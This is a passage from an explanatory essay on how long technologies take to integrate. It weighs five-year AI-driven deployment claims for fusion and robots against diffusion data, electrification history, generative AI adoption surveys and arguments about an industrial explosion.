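# How Long New Technologies Take to Integrate, and Whether Five-Year Promises for AI-Driven Technologies Are Credible

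## What a deployment claim says and how integration is measured

New technologies usually take years, and often decades, to go from a first working prototype to everyday use. Integration is the process by which a technology becomes a working part of existing infrastructure, firms, rules and habits. Officials, company executives and researchers often say that artificial intelligence (AI) will shorten this to about five years, even for speculative technologies such as fusion power and general-purpose robots, which nobody has yet shown to work at the scale and reliability their intended use requires. Each of these predictions is a deployment claim, a statement that a named technology will be in use at some scale and place by some date.

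Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, made such a claim to the BBC in September 2025 about electricity from nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. Rowlatt's *US energy chief tells BBC nuclear fusion will soon power the world* quotes him as saying that, with AI and the work of American national laboratories and companies, "we will have that approach about how to harness fusion energy multiple ways" within five years. Wright then said that "it'll be on the electric grid, you know, in eight to 15 years."

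These are two separate claims, one that we will know how to harness fusion by 2030 and another that fusion will produce electricity sometime between 2033 and 2040. The article blurs them with a headline that fusion will "soon power the world" and an opening line that AI will have "enabled the harnessing of nuclear fusion" within five years. Someone who reads only that far will probably expect fusion power in 2030, but Wright gave that date only for knowing how to harness it.

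Days later Wright repeated both claims on television but changed the date in the first. Bloomberg's *Fusion Power Possible in Eight Years, US Energy Chief Says* (2025) reports his belief that "we will know the commercial pathway to fusion during the Trump administration", which ends in January 2029. He said commercial electricity could take as little as eight years and that he would be very surprised if it took more than 15. The headline is accurate but omits the 15-year figure.

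### The parts of a claim

Any deployment claim has five parts that a reader can look for: an event, a scale, a place, a date and the conditions on which the rest depends. Wright's two sentences to the BBC come apart like this:

| Part | Know-how claim | Grid claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Having an "approach" to harnessing fusion | Fusion "on the electric grid" |
| Scale | None given | None given |
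| Place | None given | "The electric grid"; in Rowlatt's paraphrase, grids around the world |
| Date | By September 2030 | 2033 to 2040 |
| Conditions | AI, and work at US laboratories and companies | None given |

The weakest part of the know-how claim is how it defines its event. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide to writing questions for forecasters, uses a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked into the future could give a definite answer. Wright's first claim would fail, because one physicist might accept a promising reactor design as "that approach" while another would require a machine that had run for months.

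The grid claim is better, but it doesn't specify a scale. Both a single experimental plant feeding a few megawatts into the network for an afternoon and a fleet supplying a tenth of the country's electricity would satisfy it. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, had the same problem when checking old predictions against events. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as fulfilled because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then does not. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins's team could check, 41% required at least a moderate amount of interpretation, often because a key term was undefined.

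Judging a forecast's date also requires a rule for how far off it can be. Mullins allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast period on either side, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success. If the forecaster had given a range, Mullins used that range instead. The study covered only forecasts of ten years or longer, but the same rule would give a five-year claim a margin of 18 months.

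A vague condition can make a claim hard to test. In April 2026 Wright said on a podcast that fusion could reach the grid within ten years "if everything goes awesomely well", according to *DOE Unveils a Roadmap for Scalable Nuclear Fusion*, published by the National Association of Manufacturers, a US trade body. If fusion power hasn't reached the grid by 2036, the claim could still be defended on the grounds that something went wrong along the way. A condition that named a budget or a completed test facility would be easier to check.

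Small changes of wording can also change which event is being promised. In October 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2025) stated the aim to "deliver commercial fusion power to the grid by the mid-2030s". The final version, in the department's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026), is to "support fusion pilot plants and commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s". A pilot plant is a test, and a department can support one even if no customer buys its electricity.

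The natural way to check a new promise is against a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the promised result arrived on time. Nobody can compute that share from claims that could never have turned out false.

### From invention to widespread use

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance or rate of diffusion of something useful. The definition lists invention and diffusion separately, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

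In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found no agreed definitions of the stages in between, so they wrote their own. They date invention from the first laboratory test of a working prototype. For solar power, they count from the silicon cell built at Bell Laboratories in 1954, although physicists had established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s. Counting from the selenium work instead would add some 75 years to solar power's measured history.

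First commercial use is the first sale or paid operation outside demonstration projects. For power stations, Gross and colleagues count the first commercial units to supply the grid and exclude early demonstrations and prototypes, even those connected to the grid. By that standard, an experimental fusion plant that exported some electricity would be "on the electric grid", in Wright's phrase, but not yet in commercial use.

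The formative phase is the years around first commercial use, when developers test a technology and sell it in small early markets. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) describes this phase as a period of uncertainty in which developers improve a product and try it out in niches. Diffusion, the technology's broad spread through a market, follows.

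The threshold for "widespread" use is largely a matter of convention. Gross and colleagues set it at 20% of a technology's peak use and say that 15% or even 50% would also have been defensible. Because they measure against the technology's own peak, a type of power station can count as widespread while supplying a small part of a country's electricity. They also list the energy historian Vaclav Smil's much stricter definition, which requires 25% of the world's energy supply.

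"Deployed" can refer to almost any stage in this process: a demonstration in the field, the first paying customer, a product that anyone may order, or use by a large part of the market. Engineers try to define the early stages more precisely with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale of technical maturity that usually runs from 1 to 9. On the International Energy Agency (IEA) scale, TRL 9 means commercially available, which is the meaning used below. Other scales define level 9 differently, so a promise to reach TRL 9 in five years depends on the scale used. In the National Academies' *The Power of Change* (2016), level 9 is wide-scale commercial deployment, and early commercial deployment is level 8. The European fuel cell programme's definition, reproduced in fuelcellbuses.eu's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels*, requires only that a system be proven in an operational environment,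 even if none have been sold.

Availability is also a poor guide to use. The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports that about 115 of the 640 energy technologies the agency tracks are on the market but not deployed, and that almost 80 of these had reached the market more than five years earlier. The IEA has extended the technology readiness level (TRL) scale beyond TRL 9 by adding level 10, integration at scale, and level 11, proof of stability, which means predictable growth. Only 20% of the technologies already at TRL 9 in 2020 have since moved further.

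Such technologies are often held back by a lack of complementary changes, which are the other investments, skills, rules and reorganisation that a technology needs before it delivers its benefits. The IEA's commentary gives the example of proven equipment that makes electricity networks more resilient. Regulators write rules to avoid risks to the power supply, and network companies keep buying older equipment. Some complementary changes can happen at the same time, while others can start only after earlier ones are finished. The longest chain of dependent steps is called the critical path. It sets the shortest possible duration of a project, so speeding up work outside it does not finish the project sooner.

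### Arrival and intensity

A technology in use in one country may be absent from another. Economists measure this delay as an adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its arrival in a given country. The World Intellectual Property Organization working paper *How do new technologies diffuse* estimates an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries over the last two centuries.

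Intensity of use is how much adopters use a technology, as distinct from how many have adopted it. In the same working paper, developing economies reach on average about half the intensity of advanced ones. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) finds that over 200 years, adoption lags in slow countries have shrunk towards those in fast ones, while the gap in intensity has widened. A claim that a technology will have "reached" some country by a given date has therefore become easier to fulfil, but it is a weaker guide than it used to be to how much people there will use the technology.

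### The logistic curve

Once a technology has begun to spread, its use over time tends to follow an S shape, slow at first, then steep, then flat as the market fills. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

share = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

The share is the level of use as a fraction of its eventual ceiling, t is the year, t0 is the year in which the technology reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. The steepness is easier to picture when k is converted to the growth duration, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

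To derive it, divide the share already reached by the share still to come. The formula then reduces to

share/(1 − share) = e^(k(t − t0))

This ratio is 1/9 at 10% and 9 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. The ratio grows by a factor of e^k each year, so the growth duration T satisfies e^(kT) = 81. Taking logarithms gives T = ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k.

Greene and colleagues, who fitted such curves to national adoption records, supply two useful values. The median k in their data is 0.16. For the most recently commercialised technology, which came to market in 2011, it is 0.61. With k = 0.16, five years multiply the ratio by e^0.8, or about 2.2. A technology that starts at 10% goes from a ratio of 0.11 to one of 0.25, which is a share of about 20%. With k = 0.61 the multiplier is about 21, the ratio climbs to 2.3, and the share reaches about 70%. The same arithmetic from a 1% start, where the ratio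 is 1/99, gives much smaller numbers:

| | k = 0.16 | k = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth duration (10% to 90%) | 27.5 years | 7.2 years |
| Share five years after 10% | about 20% | about 70% |
| Share five years after 1% | about 2% | about 18% |
| Time from 1% to 10% | 15 years | 4 years |

The starting point therefore matters as much as the speed. Even on the fast curve, a technology that starts at 1% of its eventual use is still below 20% five years later. To reach 50% in that time, it would need a k of about 0.92.

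The curve has limits as a test of five-year claims. Its percentages are shares of the technology's own ceiling, so a technology can reach 70% and still fill only a small niche. Greene and colleagues could include only technologies that made it to market, which leaves out every failure and the years before the first sale. A speculative technology has not yet started on the curve, so the years before its first sale must be added to any duration in the table. Another limit favours the optimists, because Greene and colleagues discarded any fit with k above 1 as possibly implausible. Their sample therefore cannot contain a growth duration shorter than about 4.4 years, and the lack of faster cases is not evidence that there were none.

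There are three competing views on how AI affects these timescales. The first is that integration takes decades with or without AI. The second is that advanced AI could shorten it to a few years, especially if it brings full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do all the mental and physical work that people now do in production. The third is that the pace depends on the kind of technology.

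## The view that integration takes decades

The best-known case for slow integration is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. In "A guide to understanding AI as normal technology" (2025), they explain that they expect the economic effects to come slowly even if AI's abilities keep growing fast, so a new breakthrough wouldn't be evidence against their view.

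The essay is about the spread of AI itself, but it also matters for fusion and robots, because promises that AI will speed up these technologies depend on laboratories, manufacturers and regulators putting AI to good use in time. Several of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as safety testing and slow-moving institutions, can also delay fusion power stations and robots themselves.

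### Four stages, each with its own speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. By invention they mean any new method or capability, which is broader than the first laboratory test of a prototype. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides named after the essay, gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and its own speed limits:

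| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation: products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption: early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
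| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

An AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". For them, diffusion depends on how many people use the model, for how long and for what. In September 2025 they gave the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

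A model that does well in a test may also fail as a useful product. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes its authors' more general point that the tasks easiest to score tend to be the least like real professional work.

The stages also feed into one another. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed three hours of training to surpass every human at chess, because it could learn by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to gather experience on real roads before each improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think most tasks are more like driving than chess. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, or unwritten, so developers can learn it only through use. Discovering new knowledge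 may require trials on people or institutions, and societies limit the speed of such trials.

The limits are tightest where errors are dangerous. The medical software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The essay concludes that in safety-critical fields the spread of AI "lags decades behind innovation".

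The most important premise for five-year claims is that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better model can't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of failing to modernise are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up steps that weren't holding up the work, because earlier waves of technology had already made those steps efficient.

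Narayanan and Kapoor describe their framework as "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they think societies should keep their safety limits. A government that waived safety reviews could speed up integration without proving them wrong about the obstacles. The credibility of a deployment claim therefore depends partly on whether it requires a change in the rules and, if so, whether somebody with the power to make that change intends to.

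### Electric motors in factories

The standard precedent for slow integration is the electric motor. The economist Paul David used it in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electrical generator), to explain why computers seemed to be doing so little for productivity. The light bulb was invented in 1879, and companies opened the first central power stations in the 1880s. But around 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on David's work.

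Factories were slow to change as well. In a typical plant, a steam engine or water wheel turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how owners first fitted electric motors to this system. Under "group drive", each motor turned one section of shafting, which ran a group of machines, and the building and its layout stayed the same. Owners had good reason to stop there, because the old plants still worked and replacing them would not have been profitable.

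After 1914–17 the real price of electricity fell substantially as utilities built large power stations and connected them in regional networks. The price also fell because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and new holding companies brought in capital.

In the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good, firms built new plants around "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. They no longer needed the shafts or the heavy walls that held them up, so they could build on a single storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest of the factory. Materials moved through the plant faster and more reliably.

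Productivity growth picked up only at this point. David and Wright measure total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80% in the same ten years. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that pace corresponds to a growth duration of about 32 years, slightly longer than the median in Greene and colleagues' data. Electrification was therefore not spreading especially fast, even in the decade when its benefits finally arrived.

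The redesign of factories explains only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the restrictive laws that followed, and by the early 1920s the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the surge came from the new factories and the new labour market together. The forty-year delay therefore can't be used to measure how long reorganisation takes, since cheaper power or more expensive labour in 1900 might have shortened it.

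### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a factory costs money before it earns any. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson extended this observation to new technologies in general and called the pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a technology with many uses also has to pay for complementary changes such as training, new procedures and reorganised teams. National statistics include the cost of this work but mostly miss its value, because the firm does not sell its improved organisation as a product. Measured productivity therefore stalls or dips at first and rises later, following a curve shaped like the letter J.

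Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. It buys an AI system and assigns ten workers to reorganise the business around it for two years. From the third year, all 100 are back in production and each makes 1.15 units a year.

| Year | Workers in production | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
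| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 | 115 |

In year 2 the firm was as productive as before, but it put a tenth of its effort into something the statistics left out, so the fifth column alone makes it look as if the AI system had made the firm 10% less productive. In year 3 the same omission makes the technology's contribution look too large. The firm has invested 20 units' worth of work, and part of the 15 extra units is the return on that investment. If the return is 5 units, the technology itself has added only 10, but someone who ignored the investment would attribute all 15 to the technology.

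The J-curve is a useful warning against dismissing a technology too early, but it also makes the decades view harder to test, because weak productivity figures in the first years can be followed by large gains or by none. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence on whether people are using the technology more intensively and whether firms are actually reorganising.

### How far generative AI has spread

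The spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is a current test of this view. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey finding that about 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults in three years. But most people used generative AI rarely. It was involved in 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, which implied a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. They added that computers had cost far more than chatbots do, so comparing the numbers of users reveals little about how heavily people used each technology.

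Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists behind that survey, reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that 27% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and only 10% used it every workday. They have continued the survey, and their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, now runs to the second quarter of 2026. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026) gives the figures for all adults, and *Does generative AI save time at work?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis) gives those for weekly use and hours.

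| Measure (US, ages 18 to 64) | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours in which workers use it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The figures in every row have risen, but the share of people who use AI is still much larger than the share of hours in which they use it. Equitable Growth's column describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. Fewer than 3% of individual job tasks, though, are done with AI by most of the people who do them.

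The details fit the idea of speed limits fairly well. One common prediction, based on the content of the job, was that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do. Adoption is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules apply and mistakes can have serious consequences. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning takes time, but also that use will deepen as more people gain experience.

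Figures for firms vary much more, because the surveys count different things. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and this change in wording raised the figure to about 18%. On the new question, the share was 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

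Larger firms are much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated a recent average usage rate of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment.

Other sources give much higher numbers. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in an index compiled by Ramp, a corporate spending company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Ramp's index covers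 only Ramp's customers, and neither adoption rate shows how much staff use AI.

The Census series is probably the best guide to the pace of adoption, although it may be about to break again because, since 19 October 2026, the bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI to comply with an executive order. So far the rise has been steady enough for firms to foresee it. At the start of 2025 about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The 24.6% figure for early October is only slightly above that range.

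Applying the logistic formula to these figures gives rough estimates of how long AI use would take to grow from 10% to 90%. Assuming each measure eventually reaches 100%, the share of businesses using AI would take about 9 years, based on Census data since November 2025. The share of workers who use it for their job would take about 15 years, and the share of work hours in which they use it about 17. The estimates are longer for measures of deeper use, but all three are much shorter than the 32 years for factory electricity. A ceiling below 100% would shorten them, and with so little data each could be off by several years. At the recent pace, workers would be using AI in half of all work hours by about 2036.

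That is faster than the essay's "decades" suggests, but the evidence on productivity supports the essay more. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper from November 2026 by Carollo, Crane and colleagues, finds that AI's effect on productivity across the economy appears small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the paper attributes this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years.

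Workers' own estimates support the same conclusion. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick and colleagues ask people how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The answers, which are only guesses, put the time saved at 2.2% of all work hours, up 0.6 percentage points in less than two years. If workers had turned all of that increase in saved time into extra output, it would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to growth. Output per worker grew by 2.17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so AI would account for perhaps a sixth of that growth.

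Productivity could still surge later. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity and that most of the transition is still ahead. The executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which would be more than most of them have seen so far but far less than the gains of the 1920s.

### Fast integration inside AI companies

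AI companies have integrated the technology much faster than the economy as a whole. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT. The 2025 essay described AI's impact on real-world software engineering as modest, which is no longer accurate, at least at Anthropic.

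Narayanan and Kapoor's premises can explain much of the difference. Programmers can run a piece of code to see whether it works, and most mistakes are easy to fix. The staff are experts in the tool, and nobody has to persuade a cautious customer to buy it. A hospital or a power company has none of these advantages. But the example shows that an organisation can reorganise its central activity within a few years when it faces few such constraints, so organisations don't always learn as slowly as factories did when they electrified.

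The share of code written with AI measures how much a company uses the technology, not how much more it gets done. The nearest official figure for that covers the whole information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there grew 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

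That is well above the sector's average of 7.68% a year since 2010, and AI may be part of the reason. But the sector employs only 1.8% of American workers. Some of the gain may come from selling AI rather than using it, since Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. One good year in a sector where productivity usually grows fast is weak evidence about AI's effect on productivity in hospitals or on construction sites.

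### Objections and replies

The factory story assumes that people have to reorganise their work around the technology. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt to the job instead. An AI system could learn a firm's procedures, write the software that connects it to old databases and train the staff. Firms that adopted it quickly would then take business from the rest, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws.

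ChatGPT's "thinking" models provide some evidence for this. Their use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to longer thinking automatically, so users didn't need years to learn the feature.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the hardest obstacles to adoption, such as liability, professional rules and agreements between organisations, lie outside the AI system, and a clever product cannot remove them. They also doubt that competition always helps. In law, for example, if both sides in a dispute can produce documents faster, they may produce more of them. The low use of AI among medical secretaries supports the reply, because much of their work is paperwork that AI can do. I expect the objection to hold for habits and fiddly technical problems, but not where adoption requires someone else's permission.

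Software also needs no new factories. David and Wright attribute much of the delay in electrification to old plants that were still too good to scrap, and a firm that subscribes to a chatbot doesn't have to scrap anything. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that instant deployment has removed one bottleneck and has probably made diffusion "slightly faster", but they think it mostly makes adoption feel faster. People now have to decide about each new feature as soon as it appears, whereas they once had years to think about buying a computer because computers were expensive. Learning to use the tool and changing the organisation around it still take time.

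The growth durations above suggest that "slightly" is an understatement, at least for the number of users. But the objection doesn't apply to most speculative technologies. A fusion plant is itself a new factory, and a general-purpose robot has to be built in one. Even AI depends on heavy construction, and Carollo and colleagues report that the boom in data centres has already pushed up the price of memory chips.

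A more radical objection is that AI able to replace a worker would require less reorganisation than a tool does. A firm has to redesign jobs around a new tool, but it can put a capable new hire into an existing job. If AI could fill a job in the same way, surveys of how people use chatbots would be weak evidence of how fast such AI would spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. They expect people to keep specifying what they want and supervising the result, because poorly controlled AI would make too many costly errors. Much of the knowledge that a job requires is also unwritten, though this point is weakened by the fact that human recruits lack that knowledge too and usually pick it up in months. The underlying disagreement is over whether AI will be able to learn on the job as a person does. *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*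 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a related distinction, made by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors, between competence in individual tasks and the ability to coordinate work within a firm. An AI system that could do only individual tasks would still be a tool.

*AI is not normal technology*, a response to the essay, objects to any use of early evidence. It accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because slow diffusion up to 2026 shows only how fast firms absorb the AI they have had so far, and more capable systems could change the pace.

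Narayanan and Kapoor's reply rests on their claim that the limits are external, even for AI that improves itself. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to such self-improvement. Carollo and colleagues now cite the use of AI coding tools to accelerate AI research and the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. These advances belong to the invention stage, so they don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion. But the two concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts improving itself.

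## The view that advanced AI could make five years enough

The case for a much faster pace assumes that AI replaces workers instead of serving as their tool. If AI could do everything scientists, engineers and factory workers do, companies could manufacture their workforce, and a shortage of skilled people would no longer slow research or construction.

The argument concerns both how fast AI could invent things and how fast robots could build them. A promise of fusion power in five years depends on both, because somebody has to design a working commercial reactor and then build it.

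### Decades of biology in five to ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument about invention in a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment. He predicts that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years with such AI.

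Amodei bases the tenfold speed-up on his view that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress in biology. He also thinks that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarce and that more of it would help. His example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

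Amodei also lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve:

- Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and so do the experiments that use them.
- Some fields lack data, as particle physics does.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- People slow things down through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

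He expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments, but he thinks it will never get around the last one. The limits also explain why he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. For researchers to make 100 years of progress in one year, too many animal experiments and new laboratories would have to work the first time.

Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise most of this list, but they differ from Amodei over how much of it AI can get around. Amodei argues, for instance, that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and researchers need many patients to detect an effect, so better drugs would pass faster. But he is less confident that AI will bring growth to poor countries than that it will invent new technologies, because human constraints matter more for growth.

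*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, extends the argument beyond biology. According to its abstract, AI able to accelerate research "could drive a century of technological progress over just a few years". This may work less well for fusion than for biology. A biologist can run thousands of experiments in parallel, but a fusion team may have to finish one large machine before it knows how to design the next.

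### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) develop the half of the argument that concerns building. They assume abundant AI that matches the best humans at mental work and expect physical production to speed up in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. The workers wear phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do, gives them advice and coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They get there by multiplying three rough factors:

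| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken could switch to manual work |

The factors multiply to 12, which the authors round to ten. This is the weakest number in the argument. Top firms are so productive partly because they have better workers and equipment, so the first two factors overlap. More workers and better advice also don't increase the capacity of equipment such as a blast furnace. One commenter on the post pointed out that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock. Replying to another commenter, the authors said that AI instruction alone might not make average workers as good as the best.

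The second stage begins when robots can do all physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, by two methods, that the robot population could then double in about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method estimates how quickly factories could build more factories. American manufacturing uses about two dollars' worth of buildings and machines for every dollar of value it adds in a year. If factories made only more factories, they would therefore take about two years to double. They shorten this to a year or less because they think AI could run the factories much more productively.

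The other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a top worker would do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The need for robot makers to build new factories quickly lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing the engineers and managers with AI cuts it back to about a year.

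Both methods require large adjustments that the authors chose by judgement, so the agreement between the methods is only modest support. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, whereas solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years while demand was high. For the real world, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect the first doublings to take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

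Growth would then accelerate, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. In reply to a comment, they concede that they assume people reinvest all output. Today people reinvest only about 20%, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

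The number of robots after five years depends heavily on these assumptions. If the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, there would be 256 times as many robots. If the growth rate doubles only after five doublings, there would be 32 times as many. With today's rate of reinvestment, there would be twice as many.

In the third stage, tiny machines copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence is an analogy with animals, such as fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations can double in about six weeks. Nobody has a design for such machines, and a commenter noted that living things feed on ready-made organic material, whereas industry has to smelt rock. A five-year promise about fusion or robots doesn't depend on this stage.

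### How fast an economy could copy itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses official statistics to give the argument about robot factories better support. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. He uses AGI to mean AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

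His main source is the US government's input-output table for 2017, which records what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity and ore. Companion tables record the buildings and machines that each industry owns. Together, the tables show what is needed to make more of everything, including factories, and therefore how fast an economy could grow if it put all its output into copying itself.

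An imaginary economy with two industries illustrates the calculation. Factories use machines to build more machines, and power stations use machines to generate electricity. Each factory machine builds one new machine a year and uses as much electricity as one power-station machine generates.

This economy grows fastest when each industry has half the machines. With 100 machines, the 50 in the machine works build 50 more in the first year, so the economy grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. Adding more machine works would not help, because they would have no power.

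For hundreds of industries, the same reasoning becomes an equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

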